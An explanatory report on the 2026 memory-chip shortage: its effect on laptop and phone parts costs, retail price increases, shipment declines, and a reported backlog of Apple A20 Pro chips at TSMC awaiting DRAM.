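Memory's earlier share of the cost of parts is less certain for cheap phones. Counterpoint calculated that the total cost of parts in its example had risen by 25% in one quarter with the prices of other parts unchanged, which implies that memory was already about 29% of the total at the end of 2025. Briefly's *Counterpoint warns of rising retail prices for smartphones in 2026* gives an earlier share of 18%, but it also misreports some of Counterpoint's cost shares as price increases.

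Omdia, another research firm, put memory at 59% of the cost of parts in phones under $400 in the first quarter of 2026 (Rao, 2026, *Thanks, AI companies*). Tom's Hardware's *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* cites an Omdia figure of up to 64% for cheaper phones. These figures are much higher than Counterpoint's 43% for low-end phones and 25% for mid-range ones in the same quarter, and are hard to reconcile with them. Counterpoint's figures are easier to interpret because it gives the exact amount of memory in each phone.

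The gap may have narrowed since. Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) found that the parts in a low-end phone cost 70% more in the second quarter than a year earlier, almost entirely because of memory. If memory started at 10–18% of the cost of parts, this increase would raise its share to about half.

### A worked example

A hypothetical laptop sells for $700 and contains $400 of parts, including $60 of memory and storage. The dollar amounts are assumptions, but they put memory and storage at 15% of the parts cost, the share TrendForce gives for a normal market. The other $300 covers costs such as assembly, shipping and marketing, plus the profits of the maker and retailer.

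Memory prices then rise by 80% in one quarter and 40% in the next, the increases press reports gave for DRAM contracts in the second and third quarters of 2026. The increases compound, so the memory now costs $60 × 1.8 × 1.4, or about $151. The other parts still cost $340, so the total is about $491, an increase of $91.

If the maker and retailer pass on only the added cost, the laptop sells for about $791 and they still have $300 for everything else. If they instead keep the same percentage margin, the price must rise by the same percentage as the cost of parts, almost 23%. The laptop then sells for about $860, so a $91 increase in costs raises the price by about $160.

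Some expenses grow with a device's retail price. If a retailer keeps 10% of that price, for example, it has to rise by about $101 for the maker to receive another $91.

The result depends heavily on how much memory prices rise. The table compares the example with two alternatives. One uses the midpoints of TrendForce's lower forecasts for the same two quarters. The other assumes that memory and storage reach 40% of the cost of parts, about the share they reached at HP.

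| Assumption | Memory and storage | All parts | Price if only the added cost is passed on | Price at the same percentage margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increases | $60 | $400 | $700 | $700 |
| Rises of 80% and 40% | $151 | $491 | $791 | $860 |
| TrendForce's forecasts | $111 | $451 | $751 | $790 |
| Memory and storage at 40% of parts | $227 | $567 | $867 | $992 |

The first two scenarios leave out the steep price increases of late 2025 and early 2026, so the third is probably closest to what a laptop maker faced by autumn. All three assume that DRAM and storage prices rose by the same amount, although they rose at different rates, and that nothing else in the laptop became more expensive.

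Processors also got more expensive, and TrendForce tracked the combined effect of processor and memory prices on a laptop that cost $900 in early 2025. In March 2026, it estimated that the laptop's price would have to rise by nearly 40% to preserve margins. By the third quarter, the processor, DRAM and solid-state drive had gone from 45% to 68% of the cost of parts, and TrendForce put the necessary increase at about 80%, which would bring the price to $1,620. Brands could charge less by accepting a lower margin.

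Counterpoint expected an increase of more than $150 in the cost of a premium phone's parts to add more than $200 to its retail price, or roughly $1.33 for every extra dollar of cost. That falls between the two methods in the laptop example, where keeping the percentage margin adds $1.75.

### Why do cheap devices suffer most?

Even the cheapest smartphone needs enough memory to run its operating system and a few apps. TrendForce relayed figures from Coosea, a Chinese phone manufacturer, for two chips that such a phone might use. The price of a 4 GB mobile DRAM chip rose from $7 at the start of 2025 to more than $30 by mid-November, and the price of 64 GB of storage rose from $3.20 to more than $8. Together, that adds about $28.

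By the third quarter of 2026, the increase was larger. Omdia expected memory costs in phones priced under $100 to rise by 400% in a year, according to TechNews' *AI 帶動記憶體成本狂飆，百美元平價手機恐面臨絕版危機* (2026). The article gives an increase from about $14 to about $70. It describes these figures as the cost of materials, but they almost certainly refer to memory alone, since they match the 400% rise. At $70, memory would account for most of the phone's retail price, leaving less than $30 for the screen, battery, processor and all other costs.

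The extra $56 is more than half the price of a $100 phone, while Counterpoint's $150 increase for a premium phone is only about 19% of the phone's $800 wholesale price. The maker of a premium phone can also save money by using a cheaper camera or fitting 12 GB of DRAM instead of the planned 16 GB, but a phone with 4 GB has little memory to cut.

Profit margins explain more of the difference between low-end and flagship phones than memory's share of costs does. Flagships contain so much memory that Counterpoint's estimates of that share are close for the two, and the cost of parts rose by nearly 50% in premium phones, compared with 70% in low-end ones. A company that makes $5 on a $100 phone cannot absorb $56 of extra cost, and many of its customers cannot afford a phone at $150. In March, Counterpoint expected the prices of low-end phones to rise by only about $30, compared with $150–200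 for some flagships.

### What can makers do besides raising prices?

A device maker can accept less profit. 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026) reported that the operating margin of HP's PC division fell to 3.0% in the quarter to October, from 5.8% a year earlier, as memory and storage costs rose. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after production costs and running costs such as salaries and marketing.

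Revenue at HP's PC division rose 14% to $11.8 billion while it shipped 29% fewer PCs, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026). The division's operating profit fell from about $600 million to $354 million, but profit per PC fell only about 17%. HP seems to have recovered most of the added cost in dollars, but its percentage margin shrank. The comparison is rough because HP was also selling more premium machines.

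Makers can also put less memory in their devices. Patel said in February that HP would introduce PCs with less memory and remove other features to meet customers' budgets. HP used data from the software it sells companies to manage their PCs to suggest how much memory each type of worker needed. By November, the company was trying redesigns and cheaper components before raising prices, and Ehsan names the $699 OmniBook 5 as the first result. Evertiq reported that other PC brands cut storage in their mainstream models.

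In the laptop example, halving the memory and storage would save about $76, most of the $91 increase, but the buyer would get a less capable machine. HP also wants to sell more PCs that run AI models locally, and these work better with more memory.

This reverses a long trend in phones. The average smartphone sold in December 2025 had 8.4 GB of DRAM, a gigabyte more than a year earlier, according to MacTech's *Apple's average smartphone DRAM reached almost 10GB in December 2025* (2026). 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 메모리값 폭등에 中 저가폰 '직격탄'*, reported that by July, makers of budget phones in China were reducing specifications while raising prices. Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, called it the phone industry's hardest period in ten years.

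Some makers keep older models on sale for longer. In July, *Memory costs slash low-end phone output and pressure PA shipments* (Liu, 2026) cited supply-chain companies as saying that phone brands were delaying new models and cutting production because margins had weakened. A maker saves on development by keeping an older model, which may also use cheaper cameras or processors. But it still pays the current price for the memory in each new unit, so an older phone can become less profitable too. Before the iPhone 18 launch, TrendForce thought Apple might raise the prices of older iPhones for this reason.

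A phone maker may drop a model that loses money on every sale. IDC (2026), a market research firm, reported that Android brands were cutting low-end models and moving towards more expensive phones. Companies shipped 173 million phones priced under $100 in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, shipments of these phones were almost 60% lower than a year earlier, and IDC expected them to fall faster in the second half. Dropping these models also lets makers use their limited memory in phones that earn more.

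Finally, a company can buy memory before it needs it. HP built up stocks for its most important PCs, and laptop brands generally bought parts and built machines early. TrendForce estimated that 53% of 2026 laptop shipments would come in the first half of the year, although the second half is normally busier. Buying early ties up cash and can leave a company with overpriced stock if prices fall.

### Why do large buyers fare better?

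Suppliers want to keep companies that buy memory for millions of devices, so those companies can get long-term agreements. A small brand may have to buy from distributors or on the spot market, where memory can cost more than twice the contract price during a shortage.

Large companies also have more ways to cope. HP halved the time it takes to approve memory from a new supplier, a process in which engineers test the chips in each model. About a third of its PC division's profit comes from products and services that do not depend on memory. Lenovo, the largest laptop maker, could use its scale and supply chain to limit price increases and perhaps gain market share, according to TrendForce.

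Phone shipments in early 2026 fit this pattern. TechInsights' *Preliminary Q1 2026 Smartphone Shipments* (2026) estimated that Apple's shipments grew by 9% from a year earlier, while those of Transsion and Realme, which sell many cheap phones, fell by 15.8% and 13.5%. TechInsights attributed the declines to reliance on phones under $200 and on DRAM bought at open-market prices. We cannot separate the effects of these two causes by comparing the companies' shipments, and Apple would probably have done better even if all three had paid the same for memory, because its phones have much higher margins.

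A supply contract also gives limited protection if it doesn't fix the price. HP had secured all the memory it expected to need for the year, yet its margin still fell by almost half. Its agreements let it keep building PCs, but the price it paid for memory rose with the market.

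## How much did laptop and phone prices rise by August 2026, and how did sales respond?

By August 2026, many well-known laptops cost 15–30% more than they had a few months earlier. Apple did not raise US iPhone prices until September. Reporters called the shortage "RAMageddon", after RAM (random-access memory), the everyday name for a device's DRAM. A version of the name appeared in June in *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn’t dodge the memory chip* (Oreskovic, 2026). In an AFP story of 2 August, which ChinaTechNews also ran as *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026), the TrendForce analyst Ellie Wang put memory prices for PCs and phones at five to six times their level a year earlier. Device prices rose far less because memory is only one part of a device.

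Device prices are reported in several ways that are easy to confuse. A list price is what a company asks for a specific product. An average selling price is total revenue divided by the number of devices sold, so it can rise when people buy fewer cheap devices, even if no product gets more expensive. An official consumer price index tracks the prices of comparable goods over time, weighted by how much households spend on them.

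### Which laptops and tablets became more expensive?

Business customers faced the first increases. TrendForce cited a Business Insider report that Dell would charge companies 10–30% more from 17 December 2025, depending on their contracts. ITdaily's *Dell first out of the gate with PC price increases, Lenovo follows* (2025) put Dell's increase at 15–20%. It also reported that Lenovo would apply new prices from 1 January 2026 and that Acer would pass on its costs early in 2026.

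In March, Lenovo told its Chinese dealers that some ThinkPad, IdeaPad and Legion computers would cost over 1,000 yuan (about $140) more, mainly in physical shops, according to TechNode (2026). CRN's *Lenovo Increases Prices For PCs, Laptops And Device Custom Builds* (2026) reported two more rounds of price increases for business buyers, on 4 June and 1 July.

Microsoft raised the prices of its Surface computers in April, citing memory and component costs. *Microsoft quietly hiked prices on all its Surface laptops* (Parsons, 2026) compared the new starting prices with those of 2025. For Dell's XPS laptops, Gizmodo's *Dell’s Massive XPS Price Hikes Spell the Doom of Cheap PCs* (2026) compared the prices at the time of its reviews with Best Buy's prices on 18 May. The XPS 16, which Gizmodo had reviewed that month, rose by $600 within weeks. On 25 June, Apple raised the prices of every Mac and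 iPad, some home products and the Vision Pro headset, all listed in MacRumors' *Apple Has Raised Prices on 14 Products, Including MacBooks and More* (2026). The table shows the main changes, with percentages calculated from the prices.

| Product | Old price | New price | Increase | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Pro, 12-inch | $799 | $1,049 | 31% | April | Parsons |
| Surface Pro, 13-inch | $1,199 | $1,499 | 25% | April | Parsons |
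| Surface Laptop, 13.8-inch | $1,199 | $1,499 | 25% | April | Parsons |
| Surface Laptop, 15-inch | $1,499 | $1,599 | 7% | April | Parsons |
| Dell XPS 14, 32 GB | $2,200 | $2,900 | 32% | by 18 May | Gizmodo |
| Dell XPS 16 | $2,350 | $2,950 | 26% | by 18 May | Gizmodo |
| MacBook Neo | $599 | $699 | 17% | 25 June | MacRumors |
| MacBook Air | $1,099 | $1,299 | 18% | 25 June | MacRumors |
| MacBook Pro | $1,699 | $1,999 | 18% | 25 June | MacRumors |
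| Mac mini, 256 GB storage | $599 | $799 | 33% | 25 June | MacRumors |
| iPad | $349 | $449 | 29% | 25 June | MacRumors |
| iPad Air | $599 | $749 | 25% | 25 June | MacRumors |
| iPad Pro | $999 | $1,199 | 20% | 25 June | MacRumors |

Fortune (2026) summarised Apple's price increases as 15–20% for Macs and 15–25% for iPads, which is too low for several models. The price of the basic iPad rose by 29%, and the most expensive version of the Mac Studio, a desktop for professionals, went from $3,999 to $5,299. Other retailers raised their prices later than Apple, so some shoppers could still buy at the old prices. Lenovo's tablet prices rose by less. 9to5Google (2026) found the Yoga Tab at $619.99, up from $549.99, and the Idea Tab Plus at $329.99, up from $299.99.

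For the 13-inch Surface Pro, the 25% in the table is a better estimate of the 2026 increase than the 50% that AppleInsider (2026) calculated over two years for "the same model". AppleInsider started from the 2024 price of $999, but the price had already reached $1,199 in 2025. Engadget's *Microsoft raises prices on Surface PCs due to skyrocketing RAM costs* (2026) also reported that the base model now had a larger drive.

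The evidence for HP, Asus and Acer is less specific. Oreskovic reported in June that HP and Asus, like Dell and Lenovo, had raised prices or reduced the memory in their products, but did not name models. HP's accounts give some idea of the scale.

Some increases do not appear in price lists, because a laptop sold at last year's price with half the memory is effectively more expensive. In October, James (2026) reported in *RAM prices are crazy high* that laptops with 8 GB of memory were staying on the market because of the shortage, and advised readers not to buy one.

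Consoles, graphics cards and loose memory modules also became more expensive. The day Apple raised prices, Microsoft announced that Xbox consoles would cost $100–150 more and that it would stop selling the 2 TB version. Parsons mentions a PlayStation 5 price increase in the spring, and Gizmodo reported that Lenovo's Legion Go 2 handheld had reached $2,000. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card regularly sold for nearly $5,000, up from an earlier retail price of $2,000, according to Consumer Reports (2026). A Hong Kong shop manager told AFP that the price of 16 GB of memory had risen from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500 (about US$190). That is four to five times as much, a far steeper increase than for any laptop in the table, because a module contains little besides memory chips.

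### Did the iPhone 17 become more expensive in August?

Apple did not raise the US price of the iPhone 17 in August, despite rumours that it would. On 7 August, 9to5Mac's *iPhone 17 might get price increase next week, per new rumor* (2026) quoted a post by Fixed Focus Digital, an account on the Chinese social network Weibo that posts leaks about Apple. The post said that rumours were circulating of an increase on 10 August, but gave no amounts, models or regions. On 10 August, Apple's US store still showed the launch prices of September 2025, according to KNTS's *iPhone 17 prices may rise today* (2026). Similar rumours had circulated in India, where Sriram (2026), in *Has Apple increased iPhone 17 prices in India?*, found prices unchanged on 6 August.

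The increase came on 9 September, when Apple introduced the iPhone 18 Pro. MacRumors' *Apple Raises Prices of iPhone 16, iPhone 17, iPhone Air* (2026) listed four phones that each went up by $100, or 10–17%: the iPhone 17e to $699, the iPhone 16 to $799, the iPhone 17 to $899 and the iPhone Air to $1,099. The iPhone 17 had stayed at its launch price of $799 until that day, so the August rumour was wrong for the United States. Apple discontinued the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max without raising their US prices.

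In June, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told The Wall Street Journal that the company could no longer absorb the cost of memory and storage. TrendForce had considered a price increase possible, and Nabila Popal, an analyst at IDC, had predicted one of $100 or even $200. The increase for these four models was at the low end of her prediction.

iPhone buyers in Japan did pay more before August, but for a different reason. On 17 July, Apple raised the price of the iPhone 17 there by 10%, from 129,800 to 142,800 yen, and those of other iPhones by 8–11%, according to PhoneArena. Jiji Press' *Apple Raises iPhone Prices in Japan* suggested that the weak yen was responsible, since US prices had not changed and a dollar bought more than 162 yen.

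Apple seems simply to have brought its Japanese prices back into line with its US prices. Japanese prices include a 10% consumption tax, while US prices exclude sales tax. Without the tax, and at 162 yen to the dollar, the old iPhone 17 price was worth about $728 and the new one about $801, compared with $799 in the United States. The same calculation for the iPhone Air gives $998, compared with $999 in the United States.

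### What happened to other phones?

Gibson (2026), in *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices*, reported in October that PC and laptop makers raised prices first and that a wave of increases followed in the summer's flagship phone launches. Motorola acted earlier than most phone makers, raising the prices of its budget Moto G series by the spring, Engadget noted.

MacRumors listed Samsung among the companies that had raised prices because of the shortage, but did not say which Samsung products had gone up. Chinese makers of budget phones were also raising prices by July. Android phone prices therefore probably rose in general, but these reports do not show how much more a particular Samsung or Xiaomi phone cost.

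### What do average selling prices show?

In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast that the average smartphone would sell for $581 in 2026, up 27.6%, which implies an average of about $455 in 2025. The increase is much larger than the 10–17% that Apple added to its older iPhones, and much of it probably comes from cheap phones disappearing.

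IDC's later figures show how large that effect could be. Companies shipped 533 million phones under $200 in 2025, about 42% of the total. IDC expects 180 million in 2027, or 19%, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Suppose phones under $200 sell for $130 on average. The others must then have averaged about $690 in 2025 to produce an overall average of $455. If neither average changed, the 2027 mix would still raise the overall average to about $585, an increase of 28%.

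That shift takes two years, while IDC forecast a similar increase for 2026 alone, so many individual phones must also have become more expensive. The two effects are hard to separate, because a phone that goes from $180 to $220 also leaves the under-$200 group. Memory costs are the main reason companies are dropping their cheapest phones, so the change in the mix is partly a result of the shortage, and it leaves someone who needs a $120 phone with fewer choices. But the 27.6% is not a reliable measure of how much more the same phone costs.

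HP's figures have the same problem. In the quarter to 31 July, its PC division shipped 16% fewer PCs but revenue rose by 18%, according to SiliconANGLE, so revenue per PC was about 40% higher than a year earlier. By the same calculation, the increase was about 61% in the following quarter. Laptop prices did not rise by that much, because the division's revenue also includes monitors, accessories and services. Its mix of customers changed too. Xinhua reported that revenue from businesses rose by 23% while revenue from consumers fell by 7%.

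HP also steered buyers towards more expensive machines. PCs that can run AI models locally made up nearly 60% of its shipments in the quarter to October. ChannelNews' *AI PC’s Driving Increase In HP Revenues* (2026) described both this shift and HP's price increases, which each raise the average price of the PCs it sells.

### Does the rise appear in official inflation figures?

List prices and average selling prices are not enough to work out how much a consumer price index rose, because the index adjusts for changes in quality and in what people buy. If households switch from $150 phones to $500 ones, the average selling price rises, but the index should not, provided each phone costs the same as before. If a company halves the memory in a laptop and keeps the price, the average selling price stays the same, but the index should rise because statisticians adjust for the lower quality. When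 a new model is faster and more expensive, they count only part of the price increase as inflation. An index for computers could therefore rise by more or less than shop prices suggest.

Even a large increase in that index would have a small direct effect on general inflation. If computers and phones made up 1% of household spending, for example, and their prices rose by 20%, the overall index would rise by 0.2%. A central bank would notice this, but most households would struggle to distinguish it from changes in the cost of rent, food and fuel.

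The indirect effects could be larger. Car makers told AFP that their computer systems were getting more expensive and that this could soon raise the prices of new vehicles. In June, Oreskovic quoted Deutsche Bank analysts who argued that memory had become "a distinctly macroeconomic variable" because so many industries depend on it. The article gave no official index to show that the shortage had spread in this way. The shortage clearly raised the prices of particular devices, but this evidence does not establish whether it measurably raised general inflation in 2026.

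### How far did sales fall?

Sales figures usually count shipments, which are deliveries from device makers to shops, distributors and large customers. The table shows IDC's main figures for 2026 and how they changed.

| Market and period | Shipments | Change from a year earlier | When IDC published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs, Q2 2026 | 68.2 million | −4.9% | First estimate |
| PCs, Q2 2026 | about 69 million (calculated) | −3.8% | Revised by October |
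| PCs, Q3 2026 | 62.7 million | −20.1% | October |
| Smartphones, Q3 2026 | 255.3 million | −22% | October |
| Smartphones, all of 2026 | about 1.06 billion (calculated) | −16.7% | August forecast |
| Smartphones, all of 2026 | 1.09 billion | −14.0% | December forecast |
| Smartphones, all of 2027 | 953 million | −12.6% | December forecast |

PC shipments fell in the second quarter after nine consecutive quarters of growth, according to Telecompaper's *PC shipments fall in Q2 after two-year growth* (2026). The fall was small because shops and PC makers were stocking up before prices rose. In the third quarter, they sold what they already had. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) attributes the 9.1% drop in shipments from the second quarter, when they would normally have risen, to this. The second-quarter figure therefore understates how quickly people stopped buying PCs, and the third-quarter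 figure overstates it. Over the two quarters, shipments fell by about 12%.

Lenovo, HP and Dell, the three largest PC makers, shipped 11.6 million fewer PCs in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* (2026). By IDC's count, the whole market shrank by about 16 million, so these three accounted for nearly three-quarters of the decline. HP's 29% fall in the quarter to October was larger than the market's.

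In September, TrendForce, which counts laptops separately, forecast that laptop shipments would fall by 9.4% in 2026. It had previously forecast a larger decline, but revised it because processors had become easier to get. GeekRadar links to an IDC forecast from 2 December that both PC and phone shipments will fall by double-digit percentages in 2027.

Phone shipments fell even faster. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported a record 22% decline in the third quarter and forecast no recovery before 2028. IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026) reported a smaller decline in China, where shipments fell 15.4% to 57.9 million phones, although Huawei's grew by 17.3%.

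Despite the record quarter, IDC raised its forecast for the year by roughly 35 million phones between August and December. The second half was apparently bad, but less so than IDC had expected. The outlook for 2027 is worse. Eastmoney's *IDC：预计2026年全球智能手机出货量下降12.6% 2027年进一步下降12.6%* (2026) reported that shipments would fall below a billion for the first time since 2012. Its headline gives the 2027 decline of 12.6% for both years, but the text has the correct 14.0% for 2026. IDC also cut its 2027 forecast for phones under $200 from 285 million to 180 million. If both annual forecasts hold, companies will ship about a quarter fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025.

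These declines happened partly because makers lacked parts and withdrew models that had become unprofitable, so they do not measure how strongly shoppers react to higher prices. But some buyers did hold back. The manager of a Hong Kong shop that builds PCs told AFP that business had halved since prices began rising in September 2025, and that customers who did not need a new computer were waiting or choosing less memory. One Hong Kong shopper added memory to an old laptop and then no longer wanted a new one.

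In August, IDC forecast 16.7% fewer phones in 2026 at an average price 27.6% higher, which would still increase phone revenue by about 6%.

### How far can memory alone be blamed?

In December 2025, Dell raised prices for business customers roughly in proportion to the amount of memory in each PC. According to TrendForce, PCs with 32 GB would cost $130–230 more and those with 128 GB $520–765 more. That is about $4–7 per gigabyte for the smaller configuration and $4–6 for the larger. The increases would not have followed the amount of memory so closely if Dell had mainly been passing on tariffs or shipping costs.

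Apple's price increases are also consistent with the rise in memory costs. At Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter, $1.90 per gigabit, the 16 GB in a basic MacBook Air costs about $243. If that price had quadrupled in a year, as Fortune said memory and storage costs had, the memory would cost about $182 more than before. Apple raised the laptop's price by $200, but storage had also become more expensive, so Apple may not have passed on the whole increase. This agrees with TrendForce's view, cited in MacRumors' *Apple Could Raise iPhone 17 Prices When iPhone 18 Pro Debuts* (2026), that Apple had given up part of its margin on MacBooks. The calculation is rough because Apple's contract prices are secret and Counterpoint's average includes HBM.

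Memory explains less of the $700 increase on the Dell XPS 14. At the same average price, its 32 GB of DRAM cost about $486, so DRAM could not account for the full increase even if it had been free before. A Dell spokesperson mentioned component costs "along with other factors", one of which could be Dell's margin. In the laptop example from the previous section, a maker and retailer that kept the same percentage margin added about $1.75 to the price for each extra dollar of cost. At that rate, about $400 of extra cost would explain the $700 increase, and more expensive DRAM and storage could plausibly add that much.

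Storage costs also contributed to the price increases. Apple named both memory and storage in its June statement, and Dell charged business customers another $55–135 for a laptop with 1 TB of storage. In September, the laptop brand XMG raised its prices and warned that costs were rising for parts well beyond memory and drives, according to TechRadar's *'This is no longer just about RAM and SSDs'*. XMG also reported that laptop DDR5 cost nearly six times as much as before the shortage, so memory was still a large part of the problem.

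Tariffs contributed to some American price increases. In February, HP said it was raising prices to offset US import tariffs, according to Newswav's *HP reckons memory chip crunch will linger next year*. But tariffs don't explain the increases later in the year well. 24/7 Wall St. reported that tariff refunds added 11 cents to HP's earnings per share in the quarter to July and 15 cents in the next quarter. Meanwhile, HP's revenue per PC rose faster than before. Prices also rose in China and Hong Kong, where US tariffs do not apply.

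Exchange rates explain almost all of the iPhone price increases in Japan, but neither they nor a shift towards expensive models can explain why an American company raised the US price of the same laptop. The shift does account for much of the rise in average selling prices.

Memory and storage costs together were therefore the main cause of the 2026 price increases on named products in the United States, and they may account for all of Apple's increase. Decisions about margins and the cost of other parts probably also raised the prices of Dell's XPS and Microsoft's Surface.

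### What did laptops cost in the November sales?

Shops heavily discounted some of the same laptops in late November. MacRumors headlines listed the MacBook Neo at $599, the MacBook Air from $989.10 and the newer M6 MacBook Pro at $1,799. The Neo was back at its list price from before June, but that offer ended within hours. The Air was about $110 cheaper than its old list price, while the MacBook Pro still cost $100 more than the previous model had before the increase.

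Shops cut prices every November, so these discounts don't mean that the earlier price increases had been reversed. The fair comparison is with the sale prices of November 2025, not last spring's list prices. IDC had predicted in October that shops with too many PCs in stock might offer promotions, but it did not expect prices anywhere near those of a year earlier.

Many of the discounted laptops probably also came from older stock with cheaper memory. The discounts would be harder to repeat on newer machines. HP's latest operating margin on PCs was 3.0%, which is $21 of operating profit on a $700 sale.

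## Why were about $1 billion of Apple's A20 Pro chips waiting at TSMC?

In early August 2026 Tim Culpan, a journalist in Taipei who writes the newsletter Culpium, cited unnamed sources in reporting that TSMC had about $1 billion of Apple's A20 Pro processors that it could not finish because the memory for them had not arrived. The A20 Pro runs the iPhone 18 Pro, which was weeks from its launch. Within a week Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities who follows Apple's suppliers, agreed that memory was short but denied that the chips had piled up. Neither Apple nor TSMC appears to have confirmed the figure, so a backlog that large may never have existed.

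### What did Culpan report?

The free part of Culpium's newsletter *Apple is Scrambling for DRAM Weeks Ahead of Ultra, iPhone 18 Launch* described phone assemblers working with Apple to rush shipments of mobile DRAM. Culpan kept the details for subscribers, but other outlets soon reported them. According to passages Christoffel quoted in *iPhone 18 Pro could have limited availability right after launch*, TSMC was making the A20 Pro on N2, its newest manufacturing process, with "good volume and yields", meaning that it was producing enough wafers and most of the chips on them worked. The wafers were piling up at the next stage, where TSMC joins each processor to its DRAM. Apple and its assemblers still expected to meet initial demand, but they worried that online waiting times would lengthen quickly and shops would run out.

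钛媒体's *台积电N2制程产能充足但DRAM短缺，苹果iPhone 18备货面临压力* summarised Culpan's report in Chinese on 6 August, and TechRadar's *TSMC reportedly has $1 billion of Apple chips awaiting delivery of DRAM* followed on 10 August. These articles, like those in TechSpot and Tom's Hardware, repeat Culpan's account without adding sources of their own, so they don't independently confirm it.

TweakTown's *$1 billion in TSMC chips for Apple's new iPhone 18* differs from Culpan's account. It put the value at over $1 billion, linked the scramble to Apple's failed talks with CXMT, and named an older packaging method. These differences might come from a second source, but they could also be errors in retelling, and the packaging method turned out to be wrong.

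### How does the processor get from wafer to phone?

TSMC makes N2 wafers at two sites in Taiwan, Fab 20 in Hsinchu and Fab 22 in Kaohsiung, and Fab 22 was to be the main one for Apple, according to TechSpot. A wafer spends months going through hundreds of steps and comes out with several hundred identical processors on it. TSMC can test these electrically before going further, to avoid wasting memory on faulty ones.

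The wafers then go to a packaging plant. TechSpot mentions pilot lines at Longtan and a larger plant in Chiayi, known as AP7, that was to take over most of the work. During packaging, TSMC connects the processor to DRAM from a memory maker, seals them in a protective compound and cuts out the individual packages. After a final test, the packages go to China, where companies, mainly BYD and Foxconn, mount them on circuit boards and assemble the phones.

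The wafers Culpan described had therefore finished the longest and most difficult stage and were waiting for the second, packaging, which held up every later stage. If packaging starts two weeks late, the assemblers have two weeks less to build up stock before launch, unless they can work faster afterwards.

### Why does a missing memory chip stop the line?

The answer depends on how the manufacturer attaches the memory, and the A20 Pro changed that.

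For about a decade, TSMC packaged Apple's phone processors with a method called integrated fan-out, or InFO. In the version for phones, InFO-PoP (package-on-package), the DRAM sits directly on top of the processor. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) notes that this kept delays between the two low. A factory packages the processor and memory separately and joins them near the end of production. TSMC (2021) listed a "bottom only" form of InFO for phone processors, which is the lower half without the memory. A company short of DRAM could keep making and testing these lower halves, then add the memory when it arrived.

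The newer method is WMCM (wafer-level multi-chip module). PhoneArena's *New packaging for Apple's A20 Pro chip should keep the iPhone 18* explains that TSMC places the chips side by side and connects them through a thin layer of wiring while they are still in wafer form, then cuts the wafer into packages. This removes one of the layers under the chips and makes the package thinner. According to a research note by Kuo, quoted in AppleWorld.Today's *The A20 chip in the 2026 iPhone may be packaged with TSMC’s*, WMCM also fills the narrow gap beneath a chip with resin and moulds a protective block around it in one step instead of the usual two, which saves material and should raise the yield.

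TSMC can't add a memory chip beside a processor once the compound has set around the processor, so it could package the processor only when it had the DRAM. Until then, it would have to store the wafers unpackaged.

A memory shortage would limit the number of iPhones under either method, but the unfinished chips would wait at different stages. With InFO-PoP, the processors could already be packaged and need only a last soldering step. With WMCM, they would still be on wafers that needed packaging and final testing, so catching up would take longer after the memory arrived.

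### Which method does the A20 Pro use?

Apple's 9 September announcement of the iPhone 18 Pro describes custom packaging that places the processor "side by side with the memory" (Apple, 2026). This rules out TweakTown's account, which depends on the memory being stacked on the processor.

Apple made the change to cool the chip. Memory on top of a processor traps heat, and moving it aside let Apple attach the A20 Pro directly to a vapour chamber, a flat sealed container in which a liquid evaporates and condenses to carry heat away. Apple says this improves sustained performance by up to 40%. Chamberlain (2026) found a much larger cooling system in the phone, which fits Apple's account, in *Inside the Tiny Unfixable Eye*, a teardown for the repair company iFixit.

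Apple did not use the name WMCM, though. It compared the packaging with that of the M-series chips in its Macs, where the memory also sits beside the processor but comes in separate packages. If Apple had copied that arrangement exactly, TSMC could have done more of the work before it needed the DRAM. WMCM is still by far the most likely packaging. Kuo and Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, predicted it, and Culpan's sources named it. In July, MacRumors also described an unconfirmed photograph of a circuit board that seemed to show it.

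The new processor also has a wider connection to its memory. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Chip Leak Indicates Major GPU and Memory Bandwidth Improvements* (2026) reported a leak that the connection would be 96 bits wide, up from 64. Apple later announced 50% more memory bandwidth, exactly the increase the extra width would give at the same speed. So Apple probably could not have made up a shortfall with memory packages meant for the iPhone 17 Pro, even if it had plenty of them.

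### How many chips is $1 billion?

Apple and TSMC do not publish the price of an A20 Pro, so any count rests on outside estimates. Wccftech's *TSMC Reportedly Hikes Prices For Apple’s A16, A17, A18, A19, M3, M4* cites a figure of $45 for the A18, the processor of the iPhone 16. DIGITIMES reported an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that the A20 would cost roughly 30% more than the A19. If the A19 cost the same as the A18, that gives:

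$45 × 1.3 = $58.50 per chip

$1,000,000,000 ÷ $58.50 ≈ 17.1 million chips

The true number is probably lower, because the A19 may well have cost more than the A18, and Pro processors usually cost more than standard ones.

The price of a wafer gives a separate check. *Apple To Shift From InFO To Wafer-Level Multi-Chip Module Packaging* (Sohail) gives an estimate of $30,000 for a wafer on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 33,300 wafers. If an A20 Pro measures 100 square millimetres, about 640 would fit on a wafer, and if 80% of them worked, each good chip would cost about $59. If the chip measures 120 square millimetres and 70% work, a wafer would give about 370 good chips at $81 each. These sizes and yields are assumptions.

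A third estimate uses TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 17e Teardown Reveals A19 Processor, SK hynix Memory*, which found that the A19 made up 18.49% of that phone's total cost. If the phone cost $400 to make, which is again an assumption, the A19 cost about $74 and a processor 30% more expensive would cost $96.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost per chip | Chips in $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A18 price plus 30% | $58.50 | 17.1 million |
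| $30,000 wafer, 100 mm² chip, 80% yield | $59 | 17.1 million |
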